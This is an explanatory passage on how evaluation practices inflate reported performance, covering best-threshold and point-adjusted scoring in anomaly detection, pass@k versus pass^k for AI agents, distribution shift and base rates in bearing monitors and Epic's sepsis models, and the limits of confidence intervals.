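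The oracle threshold, which a researcher picks using the test labels, is another kind of best-case selection that researchers still used in 2026. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) applies it to every detector it compares, arguing that a poorly chosen threshold would otherwise hide how good a detector's scores are. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) says that TSB-AD, a benchmark for finding anomalies in time series (readings taken in order over time), also reports the best value over a grid of thresholds if a detector does not supply its own alarms.

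Treating all detectors alike makes the comparison fairer, but each F1 is still a best case.

Many time-series studies combine the oracle threshold with a scoring rule called point adjustment. Anomalies often last for many readings, and under this rule a detector that flags any one of them gets credit for the whole stretch. This makes some practical sense, since one alarm during a developing fault may be enough to send a crew. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) illustrates the effect with a detector that found 20% of the anomalous readings. Point adjustment raised the share counted as found to 79% and the F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

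A detector that flags readings at random can also score well under this rule. Suppose each fault lasts 100 readings, a tenth of all readings fall within faults, and the detector flags 5% of readings by chance. It has only a 0.6% chance of missing a given fault completely (0.95 to the power of 100), so its adjusted true-positive rate is 99.4%. Its precision rises to about 69%, because a single hit makes all 100 readings in a fault count as correctly flagged, while each false alarm still counts as one. Its adjusted F1 is about 0.81, compared with 0.07 without adjustment.

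*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed this problem in theory and in experiments, and concluded that random scores could easily rival the best published methods. Five years later, practice is mixed. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) repeats the warning, and *No Scale Left Behind* does not use point-adjusted F1 as a main measure. But *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) still reports it, with the best threshold, in its main F1 column. It acknowledges the inflation and adds a stricter score, which counts a detection only if the first alarm comes within five time steps of the start of the anomaly. This is closer to what a plant needs, since an alarm at the end of a fault may come too late to prevent damage.

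Researchers have proposed several replacements for point adjustment. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether detectors with no skill could score well under them. A replacement failed on a series if a random detector reached at least 90% of the best score among six real detectors. With a single random attempt, each replacement failed on at most 11% of the 250 series in the main benchmark.

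Reporting the best of several attempts changed the result. The table shows the share of series on which four of the measures were fooled.

| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms close to an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Point adjustment limited to stretches at least half detected | 2% | 8% | 14% |

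AUROC is a poor measure here because each series has only one anomalous stretch. A random detector's AUROC is 0.5 on average, but it varies widely depending on whether the detector's scores happen to be high during that stretch. In the median series, the best of 41 random attempts had an AUROC of 0.90. Precision is less affected by luck because only about 0.3% of the readings are anomalous, so a random detector's alarms are mostly false.

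These results do not carry over exactly to other data. On one of Lyu's five additional benchmarks, the real detectors were strong enough that even the best random attempts seldom came close. On another, the precision–recall measures also became vulnerable. Lyu recommends reporting a single run or disclosing the number of attempts. An operator could also ask a vendor how many attempts it made.

The choice of scoring rule affects more than individual papers. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* attributes the field's uncertainty about which detectors work best largely to flawed evaluation. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, also warn of inflated measures.

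### One success in five attempts, or five in five

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for example by looking up a booking and then changing it. They can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so researchers often run each task several times. Two measures summarise the results very differently. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*:

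pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

pass^k = *p*^k

An agent that succeeds on 80% of independent attempts has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 32.8% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5). A brochure that printed only the pass@5 figure would give a customer little idea how often the agent fails.

The gap is usually smaller in practice because some tasks are harder than others. In the extreme case where an agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, both measures are 80%. An average success rate therefore doesn't show whether failures will be unpredictable or confined to certain tasks. Predictable failures are easier to manage because the operator can give those tasks to people.

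*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether repeated runs turn out the same way, and robustness is whether the agent copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety is how much harm its failures cause. The Princeton team tested agents on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. For the first version of the study, they ran each task five times with reworded instructions and introduced faults into the agents' tools, according to their summary, *New Paper*.

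The team has since added newer models. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give its results for two OpenAI models on airline customer service. All scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcomes across runs | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
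| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Safety | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points, but outcome consistency barely changed. The newer model's higher overall reliability came mostly from better predictability. Consistency should be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that failed every time would be perfectly consistent. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so these figures don't show what the best current models can do.

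Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* reports that reliability improved slightly across the models tested over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled technical faults well, but some were sensitive to simple changes in how their instructions were worded. An operator whose staff phrase requests in their own words would want to test for this.

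In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of much simpler tasks. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions. The researchers scored 18 models on whether they could solve a family at least once and on whether they succeeded consistently across repeated runs and related versions.

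The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. All five reached 100% on the measure that required only one success per family, but they averaged 85.8% on the one that required consistency. Some of this drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being correct, would all be correct only 88.5% of the time. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with these than with text.

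These scores probably understate how reliably models answer easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts. This selection lowers the scores, just as selecting a model's best run raises them. The company's interest does not seem to have shaped the ranking, though. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third.

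### When the best case is the right measure

Best-case scores measure capability, or what a system can do under favourable conditions. Researchers can reasonably use them to decide which approach to develop. A high pass@k, for example, shows that an agent can already solve a task and that the remaining problem is getting it to do so every time.

Sometimes one success is also all a user needs. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A computer can check a formal proof, so mathematicians can discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that works. A programmer with a thorough set of automatic tests can do much the same with code. For these users, pass@k is close to the performance they will get, although the failed attempts still use time and computing power.

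A system's best-attempt score is a poor guide to its reliability when nobody can tell which attempt was right, or when a failed attempt does damage. A customer-service agent that issues the wrong refund has made the mistake before it can try again, and wrong charges and refunds are the most common safety violation the Princeton team found. *Key Findings* therefore sets a higher standard for agents that act alone than for assistants whose work a person reviews.

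A vendor that has trained ten versions of a pump monitor should normally install the one that scored best, since it may really be better than the others. The vendor should then test that version again on pumps that weren't used to choose it, and give the plant the score from the second test.

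## What changes between the test set and the site

Even if the vendor of the pump monitor has avoided all the problems described so far, the monitor could still do worse at the plant than in the test. The test recordings could be realistic, with no bearing on both sides of the split, and the 99% could come from a single run, but accuracy could still fall because of distribution shift, the difference between the test data and the data the monitor receives in use.

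### Three kinds of shift

A dataset comes from a joint probability distribution of inputs *x*, such as vibration signals, and labels *y*, such as healthy or faulty. There are two ways to write this distribution as a product:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x* | *y*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of a fault given a particular signal, and *p*(*x* | *y*) describes the signals that faulty or healthy machines produce.

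In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes, but what each input means, *p*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. For example, a plant might start running its pumps at full load. The model would then receive many signals that were rare or absent in training, so training would have done little or nothing to correct its errors on them. A new type of sensor or pump also changes the inputs, but it often changes their meaning too, because the same reading can now come from a bearing in a different state.

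Some inputs no longer reflect the machine's condition. *Multi-Dimensional Entropy for Vibration Measurement Data Quality Assessment and Erroneous Signal Identification* (2026), which uses data from several wind farms and turbine types, lists sensor faults and shutdowns among the causes of erroneous vibration signals. Diagnostic software may give misleading results unless someone separates these signals from the valid ones.

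In label shift, the base rate *p*(*y*) changes while *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. Half the bearings in a test set may be faulty, compared with 2% of the plant's pumps. If faulty bearings vibrate the same way in both places, the true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, but a much smaller share of the alarms will be real.

In concept shift, the link between signal and fault changes. If the plant starts greasing its bearings more often, a noise that used to precede failure may now usually disappear after the next greasing. The same noise then indicates a lower risk of failure than it did in the training data. A new failure mode can have the opposite effect. If a new supplier's seals let in water, corroded bearings may produce signals that the model learned to classify as healthy.

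A plant can detect changed inputs from its sensor data alone, but it can detect concept shift only after inspections or breakdowns reveal which pumps were really faulty.

### From 93% real alarms to 22%

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real. With base rate *p*, true-positive rate TPR and false-positive rate FPR:

P(fault | alarm) = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

On the Ottawa bearing data, Vieira and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 6.53% for inner-ring faults at a true-positive rate of 90%. If half the bearings have this fault, the probability that a flagged bearing has it is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.0327), or 93%. At the plant, where 2% of bearings have it, the probability is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0640), or 22%.

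The table shows the same calculation as counts of machines. Its last column uses the 46.30% false-positive rate for faults in the cage.

| | Test set, half faulty | Plant, inner-ring rates | Plant, cage rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty machines | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| Healthy machines | 500 | 980 | 980 |
| True alarms | 450 | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | 33 | 64 | 454 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 93% | 22% | 3.8% |
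| Accuracy | 92% | 93% | 54% |

With the inner-ring rates, accuracy is slightly higher at the plant than on the test set, because the monitor recognises healthy machines better than faulty ones and a larger share of the plant's machines are healthy. An operator who compared only the two accuracy figures would conclude that the system had transferred well.

By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by the ratio of the monitor's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate, which is 0.90/0.0653, or about 13.8. This raises the odds from 1:1 to 13.8:1 on the test set, but only from 1:49 to about 0.28:1 at the plant. For half of the plant's alarms to be real, the monitor would have to multiply the odds by 49. With a true-positive rate of 90%, that requires a false-positive rate of 1.8%.

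The same correction applies to a monitor that outputs a probability. If its probabilities are accurate for a population in which half the cases are faulty, an output of 98% means odds of 49:1 that there is a fault. At the plant, the same output means odds of 1:1, or a 50% chance of a fault.

The monitor is still useful for ruling out faults. It leaves about 918 pumps unflagged, of which only two are faulty, so an unflagged pump has a 0.2% chance of a fault instead of 2%.

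The false-positive rates may differ at the plant. Vieira and colleagues calculated them separately for each fault type, so the negative cases include bearings with other faults as well as healthy ones. They also scored one-second segments of vibration, but the calculation treats each pump as one test. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever any segment looked faulty would flag more healthy pumps.

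Published comparisons between alarm systems can have a similar mismatch. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested an AI agent that raises maintenance alarms. In 20 tests on mostly healthy signals, the agent raised one false alarm and one redundant one, which the paper describes as significantly better than existing systems. But the paper also says that a longer run on healthy data would have produced more false alarms. Existing systems would probably also look better on data with more frequent faults, such as the data in one of the paper's two experiments.

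### What false alarms do to a crew

Suppose the plant replaces its annual check with a weekly one and the monitor's rates stay the same. The crew would get about 64 false alarms a week, or more than 3,300 a year, while only about 20 pumps developed a fault. Many would come from the same pumps, since a healthy pump that looks faulty one week will probably look faulty the next. For the same reason, repeating a measurement removes fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were independent.

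If a crew can inspect only half of the flagged pumps and picks them at random, it will find on average nine of the 18 failing pumps that the annual check flagged. The monitor's true-positive rate is still 90%, but the plant catches only 45% of its faults.

Hospitals have a similar problem with software that predicts sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages organs. Epic Systems, a US electronic health records company, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model repeatedly scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. University of Michigan researchers checked it on about 38,500 stays at the university's hospital. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model raised alerts on 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only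 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

The researchers warned of alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many alarms start to ignore them. False alarms can also cause harm when staff respond to them. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list unnecessary tests, unneeded antibiotics and avoidable transfers to intensive care. The equivalent at the plant would be stopping and opening a healthy pump.

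The alarm load also depends on how an evaluation counts alarms. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the second version of Epic's model, which scores patients every 15 minutes. At each site, they set the threshold so that the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis at least once before onset. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. But when they counted every high score as a separate alert and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the total, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. These counts do not show how staff reacted to the alerts.

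How many false alarms people will tolerate depends on the job. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work suggesting that a reasonable balance for sepsis might be 60% of alerts being real. At the plant, 18 true alarms would then allow only 12 false ones, a false-positive rate of about 1.2%. Raising the threshold to reach that rate would also make the monitor miss more faults. A plant could therefore set the threshold to match the number of inspections its crew can manage, then check what share of faults the monitor still finds.

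### Epic's figure and the Michigan result

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations. Researchers tested it at a Michigan hospital outside those three organisations and found an AUROC of 0.63 in a study published in 2021.

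Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms for ward doctors and nurses. Epic also said that the study left out the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. In real use, it said, the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Since the model raised alerts on 18% of stays, that is about one such patient for every 38 flagged.

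The threshold affects the number of alerts and missed cases, but it cannot explain the gap in AUROC, because AUROC is calculated across all thresholds. Tuning could explain some of the gap, since a model refitted to local patients may rank them better.

Part of the gap comes from differences in how sepsis was defined, rather than in the patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. In Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate,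 Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), he also argued that Epic's models deserve more scrutiny because the company controls the platform they run on.

Kamran and colleagues showed how much the choice of predictions matters. They scored the same model on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital in three ways, using each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time:

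| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign that staff were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The figure in the first row includes predictions made after the patient had sepsis, so Kamran and colleagues call it an upper bound. It is higher than the range Epic reported, even though the model had not been developed on Michigan patients. In the last row, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

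The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 suggests that the model was partly detecting clinicians' suspicions. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. If such orders raise the model's score, the model will appear to predict sepsis that a doctor has already spotted. Some of the fall may instead be because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less information about each patient.

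The same problem can inflate an industrial monitor's test results. If its inputs include work orders, it may flag a pump after a technician has noticed a noise and booked an inspection. The plant should ask whether the vendor counted only alarms that came before anyone suspected a fault.

Performance still differs between hospitals when researchers use the same definition. In a study of nine hospitals, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very ill patients. This is a likelier explanation than the higher base rate, which does not in itself lower an AUROC. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic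 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations, so some hospitals did match Epic's claim.

### Which of Epic's tools kept their scores

Epic sells several other prediction tools, and some did almost as well in outside studies as in Epic's own. Patel and colleagues combined the results of 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients.

| Tool | Epic's AUROC | Average in outside studies | Range across sites |
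|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | One site |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Death within the coming year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The averages may be somewhat too high, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results. Performance also differs widely between sites, which the averages don't show. For each of the five tools with more than one study, Patel and colleagues attribute at least 93% of the variation to real differences between studies rather than chance.

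Several of the lowest scores come from narrow groups of patients. The readmission tool scored 0.69 to 0.76 in general hospital populations, but 0.51 among 467 people receiving antibiotics by infusion outside hospital. The tool that predicts death within a year scored 0.82 among 215,731 older adults, but 0.71 and 0.73 in two groups of cancer patients. Patients are harder to rank by risk when they all have cancer, because the model can no longer rely on the obvious difference between a healthy 65-year-old and someone with advanced cancer. A monitor tested on a mixture of new and badly worn pumps might likewise perform worse at a plant where every pump is old.

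The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses a different type of algorithm, and hospitals can refit it to their own past patients. Epic staff told Wong and colleagues in a meeting that its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, so the vendor's figure held up, and two sites exceeded it. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

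All four health systems had refitted the new version before using it, so the study cannot show how well it works without refitting. The two highest scores came from Emory Healthcare and MetroHealth, where 60% to 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% to 44% at the other two systems, both large referral centres. Sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is more complex and harder to predict.

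The scores also leave out some difficult cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within their first hour and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases. At Michigan, which had the highest share, a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught about 42% of all sepsis cases.

The alerts may also have influenced the diagnoses. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do both. Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis rate did not change after the new version was installed, which makes a large effect less likely.

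The base-rate calculation also applies to the four sites. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but only 20% of the patients flagged there had sepsis. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUROC of 0.85, and 26% of its flagged patients had sepsis. After the exclusions, sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon (6.4% of visits, compared with 1.8%), which more than offset the lower AUROC.

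Thresholds did not transfer between hospitals either. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts, or miss far more cases, than it expected.

### Moving bearing models between test rigs

The Ottawa rates came from bearings that were new to the model but ran on the same test rig as the training bearings. Testing on a different rig more closely matches what happens when a vendor installs a monitor at a plant.

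Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, trained a model on ten public datasets to classify bearings as healthy or faulty in the inner ring, outer ring, rolling elements or cage. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On test data from the same ten datasets, the model was 99.40% accurate. The researchers then trained it on nine datasets and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each dataset in turn. Accuracy fell to between 20.26% and 63.32%, averaging about 40%.

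Zou and colleagues point out that, besides speed and load, machines may differ in bearing model and size, sensor type and position, the path the vibration takes to the sensor, and background noise. The best result, 63.32%, was on a dataset whose bearing type and speed resembled those in some of the training data.

The model did better when it only had to distinguish healthy bearings from faulty ones, with accuracy between 63% and 91% on the unfamiliar datasets. But a model that labelled every sample faulty would have been 71% accurate on the pooled test set. The share of faulty samples varies between datasets, which makes it hard to tell how much the model had learned about unfamiliar machines.

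A few labelled examples from the new machine helped considerably. When Zou and colleagues gave the model five samples of each bearing state under up to three operating conditions, accuracy on the hardest dataset rose from 20.26% to 95.63%. Accuracy across all ten datasets ranged from 57% to 100%. The two lowest results were on datasets with many operating conditions, most of which the examples did not cover.

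A plant may see smaller gains than these. The researchers chose the examples by fault type and operating condition, then tested the model on the remaining samples from the same dataset. Samples from one bearing could therefore end up in both groups, which is the leakage described earlier. A plant would also need confirmed examples of each fault on its own machines, which could take a long time to collect if only 20 of its pumps fail in a year.

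*Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relied on labels from the new machines. It trained a network on one rig, froze the part that turns vibration into features, and trained a simple classifier on those features for each new dataset. Accuracy was 92.8% on the Case Western data and 79.7% on a home-built rig with a slewing bearing, a large type that carries heavy, slowly turning loads. The features were clearly useful on both rigs, but the results do not show how accurate a finished monitor would be at a new site before any data from that site had been labelled.

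Smaller changes reduced accuracy less. Zou and colleagues also tested the model on speeds and loads left out of training, while keeping other recordings from the same dataset. Accuracy was above 80% in 17 of the 26 tests and reached 100% in several. Because the data were split by operating condition, some of the success may come from recognising familiar bearings.

The model generally did well when the new condition lay between those in training and worse when it lay beyond them. On one dataset it was 100% accurate at four loads but only 54% accurate at the highest. On another it was 88% accurate at the lowest speed and 63% at the highest. This may be because high speeds can excite resonances that are absent from recordings at lower speeds. But the model was only 57% accurate at a speed between the lowest and highest, so accuracy can also be low within the training range. An operator should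 ask which speeds and loads the vendor tested, and check especially whether the plant exceeds any of them.

### Scores and rankings

Test rigs are simpler than working plants. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) compared how well detectors found disturbances of the kind an attacker might cause, in a simulated industrial process and in a real plant, with a fixed allowance for false alarms. The detectors found fewer disturbances in the real plant, where neural networks had the lowest detection rates.

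The paper does not identify the cause. Deliberate disturbances may differ from natural faults, although earlier work found a similar gap for ordinary process faults. Both processes also ran almost entirely at a steady state, so a plant that often starts up, shuts down or switches products could give different results.

Detectors that did well in the simulation also tended to do well on the plant, although not in exactly the same order. Their detection rates carried over less well than their relative performance.

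In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image recognition models. They followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could, but every model they tested was less accurate on the new set, by 11 to 14 percentage points.

Roth takes the drop as evidence that years of reusing the same test set had inflated the original scores. This would be the selection effect described earlier, spread across a whole research field. Recht and colleagues instead concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Models with higher scores on the old test generally kept or extended their lead on the new one, whereas those leads should have shrunk if researchers had tuned their models to the old images.

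The explanations have different consequences for an operator. A fresh test set from the same source would correct for reuse. But if slightly harder images can lower scores by more than ten points, even after researchers tried to reproduce the original conditions, a plant operator should expect differences in the plant's own pumps and sensors to matter too. The operator could still use a good independent comparison to decide which monitors to try first.

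## What a confidence interval covers and what it leaves out

Test reports sometimes give a confidence interval with a score, such as 97% with a 95% interval of 96.7% to 97.3%. The interval describes how much the score would vary if the researcher repeated the test on new cases from the same source. A plant manager could easily mistake it for the range in which the monitor's accuracy at the plant will fall, but the calculation doesn't account for differences between the plant and the source of the test cases.

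### How the usual interval works

Suppose a pump monitor classifies 9,700 of 10,000 test cases correctly. Each case scores 1 if the monitor is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the monitor's true accuracy on cases from this source is *a*, a single score has a variance of *a*(1 − *a*), and the average of *n* independent scores has a variance of *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*. The square root of that variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the average and *a*. With many cases the average roughly follows a normal distribution, so it lands within 1.96 standard errors of *a* in 95% of tests. Nobody knows *a*, so the researcher substitutes the observed accuracy *â*:

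95% interval = *â* ± 1.96 × √(*â*(1 − *â*)/*n*)

For the pump monitor, the standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 10,000), or 0.17 percentage points. The margin is 1.96 times that, or 0.33 points, which gives an interval of 96.67% to 97.33%. The 95% means that if many researchers each tested the monitor on 10,000 new cases from the same source, about 95% of their intervals would contain *a*.

Now suppose that the monitor's accuracy at the plant is 92%, because the plant's pumps run at higher loads than those in the test. The test score then misses the plant's accuracy for two reasons:

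test score − plant accuracy = (test score − *a*) + (*a* − plant accuracy)

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of test cases grows. The second is bias from the shift, which is five points here regardless of the number of test cases. The mean squared error is the sampling variance plus the square of the bias, and its square root is the typical error in the last column below.

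| Test cases | 95% interval | Typical error as an estimate of the plant's 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.9% to 98.1% | 5.03 points |
| 10,000 | 96.67% to 97.33% | 5.00 points |
| 100,000 | 96.89% to 97.11% | 5.00 points |
| 1,000,000 | 96.97% to 97.03% | 5.00 points |

All four intervals exclude the plant's 92%, and adding more of the vendor's data only makes them narrower. A random sample of 30 cases from the plant would have a typical error of about five points (√(0.92 × 0.08 / 30) ≈ 0.05), about the same as the error from using a million of the vendor's cases.

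### Meng's identity for samples that are not random

The same thing happens in opinion polls, where the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact expression for the error:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity across the population. The term ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the population between that quantity and being in the sample. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample, however it was collected, as long as the recorded values are correct.

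Suppose a vendor's customers check 100,000 pumps in a year, and the vendor tests its monitor on the 10,000 with the cleanest recordings. The monitor is correct for 97% of these but only 92% of all 100,000. With *f* at 0.1, the middle term is 3, and σ is √(0.92 × 0.08), or 0.27. For the product to equal the gap of 0.05, ρ must be about 0.06. That is nearly 20 times the typical size under random sampling, which is 1/√(*N* − 1) for a population of *N*, even though many people would dismiss a correlation of 0.06 as too small to matter.

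Meng also converts ρ into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen cases that would give the same mean squared error:

effective sample size ≈ *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/ρ²

For the vendor's 10,000 clean recordings, this comes to about 30. Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. Data from a large survey suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be as informative as a random sample of about 400. The usual confidence interval would be very narrow, but the true figure would lie about 76 standard errors from its centre.

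Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In the 2016 data, the actual Trump vote tended to lie further outside the usual 95% interval in states with more voters. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 2024, when predictions of Trump's share had larger errors in states with larger samples.

The sample alone isn't enough to calculate ρ, because it has no data on the people who were left out. Meng could calculate it only after the election results were known, and he suggests using past values as a guide to future polls. An operator can do something similar by asking the vendor how earlier test scores compared with results at the sites that later installed the system.

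*Big data, big problems* (2021) defends a large Facebook-based health survey against critics who had used Meng's framework. It argues that a biased survey can still track trends, such as a sudden rise in symptoms, and that the data defect correlation ignores errors other than sampling bias. Similarly, a vendor's test could overstate the monitor's performance at the plant by several points and still show that a software update has made the monitor worse. Meng's identity also assumes that the sample is drawn from the population of interest. Recordings from a laboratory rig do not come from the plant's pumps, so they call for the simpler split into sampling error and bias.

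### Counting segments or recordings

Even when test conditions match those in the plant, the usual confidence interval can be too narrow, because its formula assumes that the cases are independent. Segments of one vibration recording share a bearing, a sensor and a load, so the monitor tends to get them all right or all wrong. Vieira and colleagues compare the problem to having several medical records from one patient.

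Suppose we test a model on eight held-back Ottawa bearings, each with three recordings, and cut each of the 24 recordings into ten segments. The model gets 93% of the 240 segments right. The margin of error is 3.2 percentage points if we treat every segment as an independent case, but 10.2 points if we treat each recording as one case.

The right margin lies between these and depends on how similar the results are within a recording. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, *r*, which is 0 if segments from one recording are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always share the same result. With *m* segments per recording, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

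design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Dividing the number of segments by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases.

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases | Margin around 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 240 | 3.2 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 126 | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 44 | 7.6 points |
| 1 | 10 | 24 | 10.2 points |

The last margin would put the top of the interval above 103%, because the normal approximation works poorly with so few cases and a score near 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from about 76% to 98%. Even that may be too narrow, since the 24 recordings come from only eight bearings.

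Tests of language models have the same problem when they ask several questions about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence from the scores themselves:

clustered variance = usual variance + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

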